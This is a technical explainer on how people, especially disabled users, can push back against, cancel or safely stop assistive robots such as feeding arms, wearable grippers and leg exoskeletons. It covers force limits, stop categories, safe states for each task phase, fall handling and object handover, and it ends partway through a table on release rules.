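The most common way to control a robot that people touch is impedance control, according to Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*. The motors make the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to a point moving along its planned path. The damper smooths the motion, and the spring determines how far a steady push moves the arm:

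F = K·x

If a spring of stiffness K holds the arm to its path, moving the arm a distance x off the path takes a force F = Kx. With K at 300 newtons per metre, moving the arm 10 centimetres takes 30 newtons. A user who can push with only 10 newtons can move it 3.3 centimetres.

That may be enough to keep a cup off someone's nose, but it won't stop the cup. If the planned position approaches the mouth at 0.2 metres per second and the user pushes back with a steady 10 newtons, the cup soon settles 3.3 centimetres behind the plan, then continues at full speed and arrives a sixth of a second late. To hold it still, the user would have to push 60 newtons harder every second, because the planned position moves ahead by another 20 centimetres each second.

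A softer spring would help, but it would also make the arm less accurate. At 50 newtons per metre, the same push moves the cup 20 centimetres, but 300 grams of tea that the software hasn't accounted for would make the arm sag by 6 centimetres. Designers can instead limit the spring's force. If it never pulls with more than 8 newtons, a user who can push with 10 can hold the cup away for as long as their strength lasts. The software can also pause the plan during a push, or cancel it when a push exceeds a threshold. Nanavati and colleagues' feeding arm works similarly, aborting its approach to the face at 1 newton.

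Without such a rule, the robot moves the cup back to its planned path as soon as the user lets go. Ordinary impedance control therefore lets the user redirect the movement temporarily but not cancel it.

### Pushing on the same control

A person and a machine can also push against each other on a control, such as a joystick or steering wheel. In *Haptic shared control*, Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) use that term for systems in which both person and machine apply force to the same control, and the control's position directs the machine.

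A wheelchair arm could work this way with a motorised joystick. To bring the cup closer, the software pushes the stick forwards. If the user pulls back harder, the stick moves back and the cup moves away. The user can feel the software's command through the stick and override it by pulling harder, whereas in an arm that blends the two commands, the robot's can outweigh the user's.

Most of the evidence comes from driving. Abbink and colleagues describe an experiment in which a motorised steering wheel improved lane-keeping by at least 30% and reduced the need to watch the road by about 29%. Its designers had kept the guidance weak enough for drivers to overpower, but when obstacles appeared in the lane, drivers with guidance worked harder and hit more of them than drivers without it. Being able to overpower the guidance doesn't help much if doing so takes too much time or effort.

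Abbink's laboratory therefore tried to avoid a contest of force between the driver and the software. In one system, the software switched to a new path once the driver had pushed far enough towards it. In another, the wheel became easier to turn away from a course that led into an obstacle. In a driving simulator, the second system reduced crashes, and drivers responded at least 0.1 seconds sooner than without guidance. An assistive arm could similarly stop pushing the joystick towards the mouth as soon as the user pulled back. The driving experiments were short, however, and Abbink and colleagues found little evidence about trust, overreliance or loss of skill over longer periods.

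### What winning means for a weak user

Abbink and colleagues argue that people always remain in control if the machine never applies more force than they can produce. This limit allows the machine plenty of force with a healthy driver, very little with someone who has weak arms, and none with someone who can't move their arms.

Exoskeletons make the problem worse, because people wear them to get more force than their muscles can supply. A relaxed arm of 3.5 kilograms weighs about 34 newtons. If the wearer can push with 10 newtons, an exoskeleton limited to that force couldn't hold the arm up. The limit would have to apply only to the force that moves the arm along its path, while the exoskeleton supported the arm's weight separately.

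Strength also depends on direction. Many people with a spinal cord injury at the sixth vertebra of the neck can bend their elbow but can't straighten it against resistance, so they could pull a cup towards their face but not push it away. A single measurement of grip or arm strength would not show this difference, and a measurement taken before a meal would not show whether the user tires during it.

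A robot can be stronger than its user and still yield, if it measures the user's push and gives up control in response. Beiter, Srinivasan and Leonessa (2024), in *Shared autonomy and positive power control for powered exoskeletons*, programmed an arm exoskeleton from the company Sarcos Robotics to work this way, with repetitive industrial tasks in mind. Their software keeps a running value called acceptance, which determines how closely the exoskeleton follows its own path. Acceptance falls while the wearer pushes on the handle with more than 33 newtons and rises when they push less. (The equation in the paper has the opposite sign, but the results match this description.)

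Someone who can push with only 10 newtons would benefit little from this. At the lowest acceptance, the published settings make the exoskeleton behave like a spring of about 180 newtons per metre, so 10 newtons would move the handle nearly 6 centimetres off its path. But because 10 newtons is below the threshold, acceptance would start to rise and the exoskeleton would push the handle back. At full acceptance, the push would have almost no effect.

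Designers could lower the threshold for a weaker user, but smaller accidental forces would then also make the exoskeleton yield. Beiter and colleagues keep acceptance at 0.1 or above so that the wearer can always feel the exoskeleton's intended action. As a result, the wearer can never fully override its task by pushing.

A person who can move only their head has to push with their chin or lips to override the robot by force. A 1-newton threshold may suit them, but they can push on the cup only once it has reached their face. To stop it earlier, they need another signal, such as a glance or a switch.

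### Pushes, bumps and spasms

A force on the robot arm may come from a deliberate push, an accidental knock of the user's elbow, or a spasm that throws their hand against it. *A Mixed-Perception Approach for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration in Industrial Automation* points out that a robot can't immediately tell whether contact is intentional.

The software first has to detect the contact. One method, used in *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), compares the torque at each joint with the torque predicted by a model of the robot. A large difference suggests that something is pushing on the arm. But a feeding robot also meets resistance when it spears a piece of food. Lippi and colleagues deal with this kind of problem by recording the task a few times with nobody touching the arm, then subtracting the forces they expect the task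 to produce.

In Lippi and colleagues' system, two neural networks then process how the remaining force changes over time. The first detects whether a person is touching the arm, and the second classifies the contact as intentional or unintentional. The arm follows the push if the contact is intentional and moves away from the person otherwise. The researchers tested the networks on people whose contacts were not used for training, which matters because people push in different ways.

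Another approach distinguishes collisions from deliberate pushes by frequency, since collisions are usually short and sharp while pushes build up more slowly. *A Virtual Sensor for Collision Detection and Distinction with Conventional Industrial Robots* does this using only the current and position of each motor, so the method works on robots without force sensors.

Spasms are harder to recognise, because they can build up gradually and last for seconds, much like a deliberate push. They can also be stronger than the robot. *A bidirectional fabric-based soft robotic glove for hand function assistance* estimates that spastic finger muscles after a stroke can produce 0.5 to 4 newton-metres of torque, while its glove can apply at most 2.8 to open the hand. Some users' spasms may also be stronger than any push they could make on purpose, so raising the threshold until spasms no longer trigger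 an override could exclude their deliberate pushes too.

Tremor is easier to filter out, because it pushes back and forth several times a second and roughly cancels out. But if the software averages the force over half a second, a cup moving at 0.2 metres per second can travel another 10 centimetres before the arm responds.

The harm from a mistake depends on how the arm responds. If the software mistakes a deliberate push for a bump, the arm may back away from a user who only wanted the cup a little lower, which is annoying, but the user can try again. If it mistakes a bump for a push, the arm follows the knock and may spill the tea. The most dangerous mistake is to treat a spasm as a push, because the robot then adds its own power to a movement the user can't control. A spasm that bends the elbow could bring the cup into the user's face.

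A robot arm could reduce this danger by yielding more easily away from the face than towards it. With stiffnesses of 100 and 1,000 newtons per metre respectively, a 10-newton push would move the cup 10 centimetres away, while a 20-newton spasm would bring it only 2 centimetres closer. The user would then need another way to ask for the cup to come nearer, but a delay of a second or two is acceptable for a deliberate request.

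### One push that changes the rest of the movement

If an arm carries a cup too high and always returns to its planned path, the user has to hold it down all the way across the table. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues treat the push as evidence that the plan was wrong. Their software scores possible paths on features such as how close the cup stays to the table and how upright it is, and gives each feature a weight. When someone pushes the arm, the software does three things:

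1. It bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and assumes that the user would prefer the result.
2. It compares the features of the bent path with those of the original and changes the weights.
3. It plans the rest of the movement with the new weights.

The second step uses this rule, where r sets how quickly the robot learns:

new weight = old weight + r × (feature on bent path − feature on planned path)

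With r = 2, a push that raises the score for closeness to the table from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 0.4 to the weight on closeness, so the cup stays lower after the user lets go. But people rarely push in exactly one direction. If the same push also tilts the cup, and its score for uprightness falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the robot reduces the weight on uprightness by 0.2 and does less to prevent spills. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues therefore tried a second version, which changes only the weight of the feature that the push affected most.

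In the first experiment, ten people corrected a seven-jointed robot arm that was tilting a cup, carrying it too high or moving it over a laptop. Each person used both the learning method and ordinary impedance control. With learning, they pushed for less time and with less total force, and the arm's path was closer to the one they were supposed to teach. They rated the arm's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7 with learning and 1.7 with impedance control, but they didn't find it any more predictable with learning. One participant said that after a hard enough push the learning arm seemed to "fall into another mode".

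Twelve people then compared the two learning rules. When both the height and the tilt of the cup were wrong, the robot learned more accurately by changing one weight at a time. When only the height was wrong, this rule protected the cup's tilt better, but the robot learned the correct height less well. The choice of rule made no significant difference to how long or how hard people pushed.

All participants were between 18 and 34, and nearly all had technical backgrounds. The researchers showed them the path they should teach, and the robot always started with a wrong one, so a push nearly always meant that something needed correcting. Pushes in daily life are less reliable evidence of an error. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, note that people in their earlier study sometimes made unnecessary corrections, particularly when the robot seemed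 competent.

A robot that learns from every push could also misinterpret a cancel. If a coughing user pushes the cup away, the software may infer that they like it lower or further from the table's edge, and bring it back by a different route, because none of its features represents "not now". The robot could learn less from a correction when none of its existing explanations fits well, a remedy Wang and colleagues attribute to earlier work by Andreea Bobu and others, but the arm would still need a rule to stop approaching.

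The timing of a push is also informative. Wang and colleagues analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people, who watched a robot arm put blocks into holes and could grab its gripper at any time. For corrections in the first 90% of the planned movement, the position and direction of the first pull identified the intended hole better when combined with timing. Timing no longer helped when the analysis included the very latest corrections.

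Those late corrections were common. For a follow-up study, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) kept only corrections from the first 90% of the planned movement, which left 876. People may have waited because a slightly misplaced block is hard to notice until the end, and waiting did no harm. But when an arm brings a cup to someone's mouth, the last tenth of a 60-centimetre reach is the 6 centimetres in front of the mouth. The follow-up software could predict when a correction would come, with an average error of about one second. That might let a robot slow down before its user objects, but neither study used its predictions to control a moving arm.

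### Releasing an object without the motor

A mechanical override lets the user's movement act on the device without waiting for software. *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping* (Chang, Torres and Stuart, 2025) describes an earlier supernumerary gripper that holds objects between robotic fingers and a part the wearer moves by bending the wrist. The wearer can quickly release an object by moving the wrist, even if the motor does nothing.

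Chang and colleagues' own device connects the wrist and a motor to the same gripper. Closing it takes about 30 degrees of movement, which the wrist and motor can share in any proportion. People used it for 81 grasps each and believed it responded to their voice, though a researcher was operating it by hand. In the middle third of the session, the motor sometimes stopped after 20% to 60% of the movement it needed. Participants closed the gripper the rest of the way with their wrists and did not drop the objects. They trusted the device less while it made errors, but their trust recovered afterwards.

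This matters because people make an estimated 4,000 to 7,000 grasps a day, so a hand device that gets 99% right would still fail 40 to 70 times. But the experiment tested only grips that closed too little. It did not test cancelling a grasp, which requires the wearer to open a grip that is already closed.

Software can also disable this kind of override. Before a grasp, the motor in Chang and colleagues' device turns to offset every wrist movement, so that the wearer can position their arm without opening or closing the gripper. If the software stayed in that mode by mistake while the gripper held something, moving the wrist wouldn't release the object.

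Designs that use the wrist suit some people with paralysed fingers. *Upper limb kinematics after cervical spinal cord injury* explains that bending the wrist back tightens the finger tendons enough to create a passive grip, which people with injuries low in the neck use to pick things up. *Integrated Voluntary-Reactive Control of a Human-SuperLimb Hybrid System for Hemiplegic Patient Support* (2021) presents a foot-controlled robotic limb that helps people paralysed on one side of the body eat with a knife and fork. Two motors make adjustments to follow the fork, but the user's foot drives the cutting movement directly, so the user can stop cutting by keeping their foot still.

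Wearers can also get out of the device entirely. A quick-release strap opens with one pull, and an open brace supports the arm from below, so the wearer can lift the arm out. The exoskeleton that Beiter and colleagues used touches the wearer's arms only at the handles, so the wearer can let go. These methods work well for people with usable hands and arms. Someone with tetraplegia may need a caregiver to pull the strap, and if the device is holding them up, releasing it could make them fall.

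### Joints that can't be pushed aside

Designers sometimes choose joints that people can't backdrive, because such joints hold a load without power. In the earlier supernumerary gripper, a non-backdrivable motor also gives the wearer something firm to press against. If the robotic fingers stop too early, the wearer can complete the grip by moving their own side of it towards the fingers.

The disadvantage appears when the joint has stopped in the wrong place:

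| Type of joint | Power on | Power fails |
|---|---|---|
| Backdrivable | User can push it aside, if the controller yields | Arm may sink, but user can push it aside |
| Hard to backdrive, with force sensing | Motor moves it when the sensor detects a push | Arm holds its load, and user can't push it aside |
| Hard to backdrive, without force sensing | User can't push it aside | Arm holds its load, and user can't push it aside |

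If an exoskeleton with hard-to-backdrive joints, such as the EXOTIC arm exoskeleton, lost power, the wearer's arm would stay safely supported but might be stuck in front of their face. Holding still is probably better than sinking into the user's lap when an arm is carrying hot tea, but it could be much worse than letting go when a device is squeezing someone's hand.

Springs or counterweights can balance an arm's weight so that backdrivable joints stay in place without power and the user can still push them aside. If the arm is holding a cup, the balance changes as the user drinks, since emptying a 250-millilitre cup removes about 2.5 newtons of weight. A little friction in the joints can stop the arm from drifting upwards, but the user then has to overcome that friction with every push.

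## What the robot should do once cancelled

The right response to a cancel depends on the robot. A robot arm carrying a cup of tea can stop in mid-air, as long as its motors keep holding it up. A leg exoskeleton that stops with one foot off the ground may fall over. According to *Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists nine risks of exoskeletons, including malfunction, which covers devices that move or stop when they shouldn't.

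The safe state is the condition a robot enters after a cancel or a fault, chosen by its designers as the least likely to cause harm. It can change during a task. An arm carrying a cup should freeze if it is cancelled while crossing the table, but it should probably back away if the cup is already at the user's lips.

### Seven ways to stop

The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop by what happens to the motors' power. *Stop Categories*, by the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, explains them. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brakes the robot under control and cuts the power once the robot has stopped. A category 2 stop also brakes the robot under control but leaves the power on.

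Robots that touch people have more options than these:

| Option | What the robot does | Stop category |
|---|---|---|
| Cut power | Motors switch off at once, and each joint locks or goes limp | 0 |
| Brake, then cut power | Slows down under control, then switches off | 1 |
| Stop and hold | Slows down, then uses its motors to stay in position | 2 |
| Yield | Supports its own weight and moves where the user pushes it | Closest to 2, since power stays on |
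| Lower gently | Lets a person or load down slowly, then switches off | 1 with motors, 0 if it works without power |
| Retreat | Moves away from the body, then holds still or switches off | 1 or 2, depending on how it ends |
| Undo the last step | Reverses its latest change, such as closing a hand | 1 or 2, depending on how it ends |

The effect of cutting power depends on the joints. Many robot arms have brakes that clamp when the power goes off, so the arm freezes. A joint with no brake and little friction goes limp. ManualsLib's *Glossaries*, from a robot arm's manual, explains that even an arm with brakes can leave its planned path in a category 0 stop, because each joint may brake as fast as it can. A fork passing close to the user's cheek could swing into it. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path.

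Schneider Electric's *Definitions* tells people to stay out of the zone of a machine that coasts to a halt until it has stopped, but someone wearing an exoskeleton can't move away from it.

According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, an emergency shutdown may use category 0 or 1, but not category 2, which leaves the power on. That makes sense in a factory, where a powered robot might move again and a worker can walk away from an unpowered one. The rule suits physically coupled robots badly, because they need power to hold, yield or retreat. Such a robot could retreat first and then switch off, which would match wenglor's description of category 1, in which the power goes off after a delay, once the machine has reached a safe state.

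But a retreat relies on the robot's software, which may be what has failed. The robot therefore also needs a separate emergency stop that cuts the power immediately, even though this will sometimes leave the arm in an awkward position.

### Mid-step, in the mouth, over the lap

Suppose someone cancels a step while one foot is in the air. Their centre of mass is 1 metre above the ground and 5 centimetres beyond the edge of the foot they are standing on. If the exoskeleton locks its joints, the wearer topples like a pencil balanced on its tip. The distance x between the centre of mass and the edge of the foot grows roughly as:

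x = 5 cm × cosh(t / 0.32 s)

The 0.32 seconds is the square root of the height divided by the acceleration of gravity. After half a second, x is 12.5 centimetres, and after a full second it is more than half a metre. Cutting the power could be just as bad, because the standing leg might fold.

The exoskeleton should therefore finish the step and then stand still on both feet. The FDA's summary (2025) for an earlier Wandercraft exoskeleton, the Atalante X, gives a walking speed of about 2 kilometres per hour. At that speed, a 40-centimetre step takes about 0.7 seconds, so the wearer wouldn't wait long. If the wearer has tripped, however, the planned step may no longer be possible. *Efficacy of stumble recovery assistance in a knee exoskeleton* (Eveld) tested a device that helps the leg recover from a stumble, but only with three healthy adults who wore leg weights to imitate an impairment.

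If the robot is cancelled while a spoon is in the user's mouth, the arm should yield first, then draw the spoon straight back along its handle with a small, limited force, and wait if the spoon doesn't move. If the arm locked instead and the user coughed, their teeth or palate could hit rigid metal. For example, if the locked arm had a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, a 5-millimetre jerk of the head would produce a force of 50 newtons, compared with 0.5 newtons if the arm yielded with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre. Pulling the spoon out at once could also hurt the user if they have bitten down on it.

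A robot carrying hot tea should mainly try to stop without spilling it. Braking at 1 metre per second squared tilts the surface of the tea by about 6 degrees, which raises it by 4 millimetres at the edge of a cup 8 centimetres wide. Sloshing can double this rise. Braking five times as hard could raise the tea by about 2 centimetres, but from 0.2 metres per second it would shorten the stopping distance only from 2 centimetres to 0.4. Gentle braking is usually better, unless the cup is about to hit someone.

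If a robotic hand is gripping the user's arm, perhaps to help them dress, stopping and holding would keep it squeezing, and retreating would drag the arm along. The hand should undo its last step by opening, then move away. But if the hand is helping the user stand up, letting go could drop them, so the robot should lower them onto a seat first. A force sensor in the robot's wrist could distinguish these cases by measuring how much of the user's weight the hand is carrying.

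### Letting go of a running drill

The wearable hand from KTH always opens when the user shakes their head. Koczy and colleagues made this gesture available at all times to keep the work safe and increase users' trust. A command that always does the same thing is also easy to remember in a hurry.

Opening the hand works well while the fingers are closing on the wrong tool, but less well when they are holding a running drill. It releases the trigger, which should turn off the motor, but it also drops the drill. From a height of 1 metre, the drill would hit the floor or the wearer's foot in less than half a second, at 4.4 metres per second. The study might not have exposed this problem, because its rules let most participants drop a tool once they had finished with it.

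A nod would turn the drill off without dropping it, but a nod also turns the drill on, so someone who nods twice to make sure could start it again.

The other risk is an unwanted new grasp, since the software may act again once the hand has fully opened. If the drill is lying on a bench under the open hand, the fingers could close on it again right after the wearer has signalled the hand to open. The researchers had also weakened the drill's trigger spring because the robotic finger often couldn't press the trigger, so a clumsy second grasp would be more likely to switch the drill on.

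Designers could reduce both risks by making what the gesture does depend on the phase. While the fingers are closing, a shake of the head would open them, as it does now. Once the hand is holding a tool, the first shake would release only the trigger, and a second would open the hand. The hand would then stay open until the wearer gave a new command to start, or at least until the tool had left the camera's view. The wearer would have more to remember, and letting go of a tool would take longer, which could matter if the tool were hot or had caught on something.

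### Reacting to a collision

An arm that bumps into its user needs to react before the user has time to cancel. *Collision Detection and Safe Reaction with the DLR-III Lightweight Manipulator Arm* (De Luca, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2006) describes a way to detect such collisions on an arm built by the German Aerospace Center. The software compares the arm's momentum with the momentum that the motors and gravity should have produced. The difference gives an estimate of the outside torque on each joint, including its direction, without any sensors on the arm's surface.

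In *Collision Detection and Reaction* (2008), Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues compared several things an arm could do next:

- Continue as if nothing had happened, as a baseline.
- Stop and hold its position.
- Stop following its path and support only its own weight, so that a person can push it aside.
- Do the same, but also use the estimated torque to make the arm feel lighter.
- Move away from the contact, faster if the contact is stronger.

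In the simplest version of that last reaction, each joint's speed is the estimated torque multiplied by a constant. If the constant is 0.05 radians per second per newton-metre, a 4-newton-metre push turns the joint at 0.2 radians per second. A point on the arm half a metre from the joint then moves away at 10 centimetres per second.

The researchers measured these reactions on a test rig and also ran collisions with a person's arm and chest at up to 2.7 metres per second. They concluded that detecting and reacting to collisions kept contact forces far below dangerous levels. However, a hard blow to the head can reach peak force within a few milliseconds, before the motors can reduce it much, so the reactions are more useful against the pushing and squeezing that follow.

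Stopping is a poor reaction if the arm has pinned the user against their chair, because the arm may go on pressing. Yielding or moving away relieves the pressure. But if the arm moves away from every contact, a caregiver who bumps into it from the front may cause it to carry the tea it is holding towards the user's face. The software therefore needs to limit movement towards the face when the arm is close to it, even if the arm is yielding.

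Feeding robots already respond differently to contact and to cancel commands. Nanavati and colleagues' arm aborts its approach to the face after a light knock but only waits when the user pauses it. This seems right, because an unexpected knock near the mouth nearly always means the approach has gone wrong.

### Choosing a way out

A retreat is a planned movement away from the user's body. The simplest path is the approach in reverse, since the arm has just travelled that way without hitting anything. But the user may have moved since, for example by raising a hand to cover a cough. Reversing is also a bad idea if the approach went too close to the face.

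The software should check any path for the whole arm, because the robot's hand can move safely away from the face while its elbow swings into the user's ribs. It can divide the path into small steps and calculate, at each step, the distance from every part of the arm and anything it is holding to the user's face, elbows and torso. It would reject any path that brought the arm closer to the face, or within a set margin of the user's elbow, which most wearers in the study by Zhou and colleagues treated as off limits. It would then pick the shortest remaining path. If the only camera is on the robot's wrist, the user's elbow may be out of view, so the margin has to be larger.

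A fast retreat takes the arm away from the face sooner, but it can spill the tea, startle the user and hit an unseen hand harder. A sensible compromise is to start slowly and speed up as the space around the arm grows. The arm could keep to the same kind of speed limit as on the approach, which is its distance from the body divided by the time the user may need to stop it. If that time is 2.5 seconds, the limit rises from 4 centimetres per second at 10 centimetres from the face to 24 at 60 centimetres. Moving from 10 to 60 centimetres then takes:

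2.5 s × ln(60/10) = 4.5 s

At a constant 4 centimetres per second, it would take 12.5 seconds.

Whether the robot should pause before retreating depends on how close the arm is to the user's face. A pause gives the user time to say what they want and avoids a sudden reversal they may not expect. It also makes a false alarm less annoying, because the action can resume from the same place. But a user who is choking shouldn't have a cup against their lips while the robot waits for instructions. If the arm is touching or almost touching the face, it could immediately back off by about 10 centimetres and then pause. Farther away, it could stop and hold. If the user gives no further command, it could then withdraw to arm's length, where most of Zhou and colleagues' wearers wanted a robotic limb near their face to stay.

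The user also has to be able to cancel the retreat, since the robot makes that movement by itself too. A second cancel should stop the arm where it is. It shouldn't make the arm resume its approach, which could happen if one button switches between approaching and retreating.

If something blocks the arm's way out, such as a table or a caregiver who has leaned in to help, the arm should not push harder. It can look for another path that passes the same checks. If there isn't one, it should hold the cup level, make a sound and let people push it aside. If the user's hand is trapped between the arm and the chair, the arm should usually reverse its last few centimetres of movement, because the hand was free before that movement.

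### When a leg exoskeleton loses power or balance

A robotic arm usually still has power and working software after the user cancels its action, but a leg exoskeleton may have to protect its wearer without either. Manufacturers have handled this in different ways.

Lifeward's ReWalk exoskeleton has a procedure called "graceful collapse", which Innolitics's summary of the FDA file describes as a gentle sitting or collapsing movement when the wearer loses balance or the device loses power. If the main computer fails, the exoskeleton switches to manual control. A safety notice from ReWalk (2018) told wearers and their companions to be ready for a graceful collapse and to get the wearer out of the device afterwards. Wearers and companions both practise the procedure. Lifeward's training form, the *ReWalk Basic Skills Inventory* (2023), has separate scores for "Stopping" and "Graceful Collapse".

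One way to lower a person without power is to use the motors as brakes. USPTO's *US 12,390,390 B2* (2025), a US patent, covers a circuit that connects a motor's two terminals through a low resistance when an exoskeleton has a fault and begins to fall. As the wearer's weight bends the knee, it turns the motor, which then acts as a generator. The current it produces resists the movement, and the faster the knee bends, the stronger the resistance. The strength of this braking at the knee is:

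damping = (gear ratio)² × (motor constant)² / resistance

With a gear ratio of 100, a motor constant of 0.1 newton-metres per amp and a resistance of 0.5 ohms, the damping is 200 newton-metres for each radian per second. If the wearer's weight bends the knee with a steady 100 newton-metres, the knee turns at 0.5 radians per second and takes about three seconds to bend by 90 degrees. In practice the torque changes as the knee bends. The braking disappears when the knee stops moving, so this method can lower a person but can't hold them up.

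By contrast, when the EksoNR, a rehabilitation exoskeleton, loses power, its knees lock and its hips swing freely, much like ordinary leg braces, according to the FDA summary. The wearer stays upright on straight legs with the help of a walker, crutches or a cane. This depends on the wearer having usable arms, and the FDA requires nearly full strength in one or both arms, depending on the person's condition.

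Self-balancing exoskeletons leave the hands free, so their wearers have nothing to lean on. The FDA summary for the Atalante X requires a safety system separate from the robot and lists it as the exoskeleton's failsafe feature.

Wandercraft's home exoskeleton, Eve, relies on a trained companion instead. According to Wandercraft, the companion also helps the wearer out of the device if something goes wrong, and the training ends with an assessment that covers emergencies. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) dates Eve's clearance to 3 August 2026, and Exoskeleton Report's *FDA Clearance for Eve, Wandercraft’s Personal Use Self-Balancing Walking Exoskeleton* (2026) gives 17 September as the planned start of US sales.

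| Exoskeleton | Where people use it | Backup if power or balance fails |
|---|---|---|
| ReWalk | Home and community, or rehabilitation centres | Graceful collapse, with a companion |
| EksoNR | Rehabilitation centres | Knees lock and hips go free, with a walking aid and a therapist |
| Atalante X | Rehabilitation centres | Separate safety system |
| Eve | Home | Trained companion within arm's reach |

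In the toppling example, the wearer's centre of mass moved more than half a metre in a second, so a companion acting as backup would have to react almost at once and then support a person weighing up to 100 kilograms as well as the exoskeleton. A companion may also not be available. In *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, Spungen, Dematt and colleagues (2024) lent veterans ReWalk exoskeletons for four months of use at home and in the community. Participants used them for an average of only 86 minutes a week, and 177 of the 403 reasons they gave for not using them were that no companion was available.

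### How often people fall

Falls seem to be rare in published studies, but the evidence has large gaps. Of the 87 studies in *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments*, only 36 gave any information about adverse effects, and one of those reported falls, in which three people fell.

Two other papers probably describe the same study. *The Importance of Studying Safe-Fall Strategies for Lower Limb Exoskeletons*, by Khalili, Borisoff and Van der Loos, reports 16 losses of balance, each caught by an overhead tether. *Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* attributes three falls by two people to programming errors and more than ten falls by a third person to faulty crutches. The larger review instead links two people's falls to crutches and one person's to programming errors. Whichever account is right,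 a home user wouldn't have the tether that kept these people off the floor.

More recent results are better. In *Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability*, people with spinal cord injuries used the ABLE exoskeleton for 242 sessions without a fall or a fracture. If falls were equally likely in every session, the true rate could still be one fall in about 80 sessions, or more than four a year for someone who used the device daily.

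People can also be hurt without falling. Spungen and colleagues recorded two fractures related to the exoskeleton, both in the foot, which happened when the person was first standing or stepping. The bones may already have been broken, and no more of these fractures occurred after the researchers added foot X-rays to their screening. Nine other fractures came from wheelchair falls, transfers and other activities unrelated to the exoskeleton. *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events* describes an earlier review of published studies and reports to the FDA that found device malfunctions, skin and tissue damage, and two fractures.

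If a fall is unavoidable, the way the exoskeleton falls matters a lot. If a person fell backwards with all their joints locked, their head would hit the ground at about 7.2 metres per second (26 kilometres per hour), assuming the body behaves like a uniform rod 1.75 metres long. Khalili and colleagues point out that healthy people bend their knees quickly as they start to fall backwards, straighten them before landing, and keep their trunk upright so that their head doesn't hit the ground. They proposed programming exoskeletons to do something similar. *Developing safe fall strategies for lower limb exoskeletons* (2017) used optimisation to design movements that would keep the head off the ground and slow the hips' impact. This work used models rather than falling people, and it requires an exoskeleton that still has power.

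### A safe state for every phase

The right response to a cancel changes during a task, so designers should choose it separately for each phase. They can also ask how the robot will respond if the power fails during that phase. If either response is likely to injure someone, the robot should not begin the phase.

Standing still is a reasonable response to a cancel in a kitchen, but not in front of a car. Wandercraft's restrictions on Eve partly follow this logic, since wearers must never cross a public street because Eve walks too slowly to do so safely. Similarly, an exoskeleton shouldn't let its wearer stand up unless it has enough charge to walk to a chair and sit down again. ReWalk (2021) told users to charge the system fully after each use, and to stop using it and call for service if the lights on the charger flashed.

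For an arm that brings its user a cup of tea, the plan might look like this:

| Phase | After a cancel | If power fails | Condition for starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying the cup across the table | Brake gently and hold the cup level | Brakes hold the arm still | Brakes can support the arm and a full cup |
| Approaching the face | Stop, or back off if very close | Brakes hold the arm still | The way out is clear and the user's cancel signal works |
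| Tipping the cup at the lips | Turn the cup upright, then back off | Brakes hold the cup tipped | None that the robot can meet |
| Returning the cup | Brake gently and hold the cup level | Brakes hold the arm still | The path is clear of the user's face and elbows |

The third phase, when the arm tips the cup, fails the test. If the power went off then, the brakes that are useful everywhere else would hold the cup tilted, and hot tea would keep pouring onto someone who might be unable to move away. A cup that swung upright under its own weight would solve this, and so would a lid that let out only a sip at a time. The cheapest solution is a straw, which works because the arm never has to tip the cup. If the power failed, the cup would stay upright in front of the user's face until someone moved it.

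## Handing over objects and handing over control

In assistive robotics, "handover" can mean that a robot passes an object to someone's hand. It can also mean the moment when authority over a motion passes from user to robot or back.

When a robotic arm passes its user a cup of tea, it hands over both the cup and control of it. While the robot carries the weight, its fingers should open only if the user has hold of the cup, because otherwise the tea will spill on the user. Once the user carries the weight, the robot has to let go, or it will be controlling the user's hand as well as the cup. Control over the release must therefore stay with whoever is carrying the weight. For the same reason, a cancel command during the handover should stop the arm but not release a cup that nobody else is holding.

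### How a robot decides to let go

Two people pass an object between them in about half a second, according to *Data-driven Grip Force Variation in Robot-Human Handovers* (2023). The review *Object Handovers* (2020) explains that as the receiver takes the weight, the giver loosens their grip roughly in proportion, and lets go faster if the receiver's hand approaches faster. In the recordings analysed in *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers with Design Implications* (2023), the receiver's grip became stronger than the giver's before the giver felt the weight shift, so givers don't simply wait to feel that shift.

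Robots usually rely on a force sensor in the wrist to determine when to release an object. The gripper opens once the robot carries less than a set fraction of the object's weight. If a cup of tea weighs 5 newtons and the fraction is 20%, the user has to lift with slightly more than 4 newtons before the gripper opens.

A grip-force schedule instead loosens the fingers gradually as the user takes the load. If the gripper has two fingers and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 5 newtons to hold a cup weighing 5 newtons, but with only 2 newtons once the user is supporting 3 newtons of the weight. The advantage is that if the user's hand starts to slip, the load on the robot rises and the fingers tighten again.

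A robot can also wait for a tug before letting go, which is a clearer signal but a poor one for a full cup. Suppose the gripper opens at a pull of 3 newtons, and the cup, hand and forearm together behave like a 2-kilogram mass. When the gripper opens, nothing opposes the pull, so the cup jerks towards the user at 1.5 metres per second squared, tilting the surface of the tea by about 9 degrees.

The last common method is timing, where the gripper opens a set number of seconds after the robot offers the object. More elaborate systems try to match human timing. *Data-driven Grip Force Variation* describes a neural network that used the forces in human handovers to learn when a giver starts to let go. It made the robot release faster, at least with the object used in training. However, half a second may be the wrong target for someone whose hand closes slowly.

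### Dropping the cup and refusing to let go

In *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, Li, Shao and Hsu (2026) compared two simple release rules with their own method. They blindfolded 12 people so they couldn't make up for the robot's mistakes, and had each person take ten objects under each rule. Three experts then judged from video whether the person had a firm grasp when the robot let go.

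| The robot lets go when | Successful handovers | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| It feels any force above 1 newton | 67.5% | Drops the object at the first touch |
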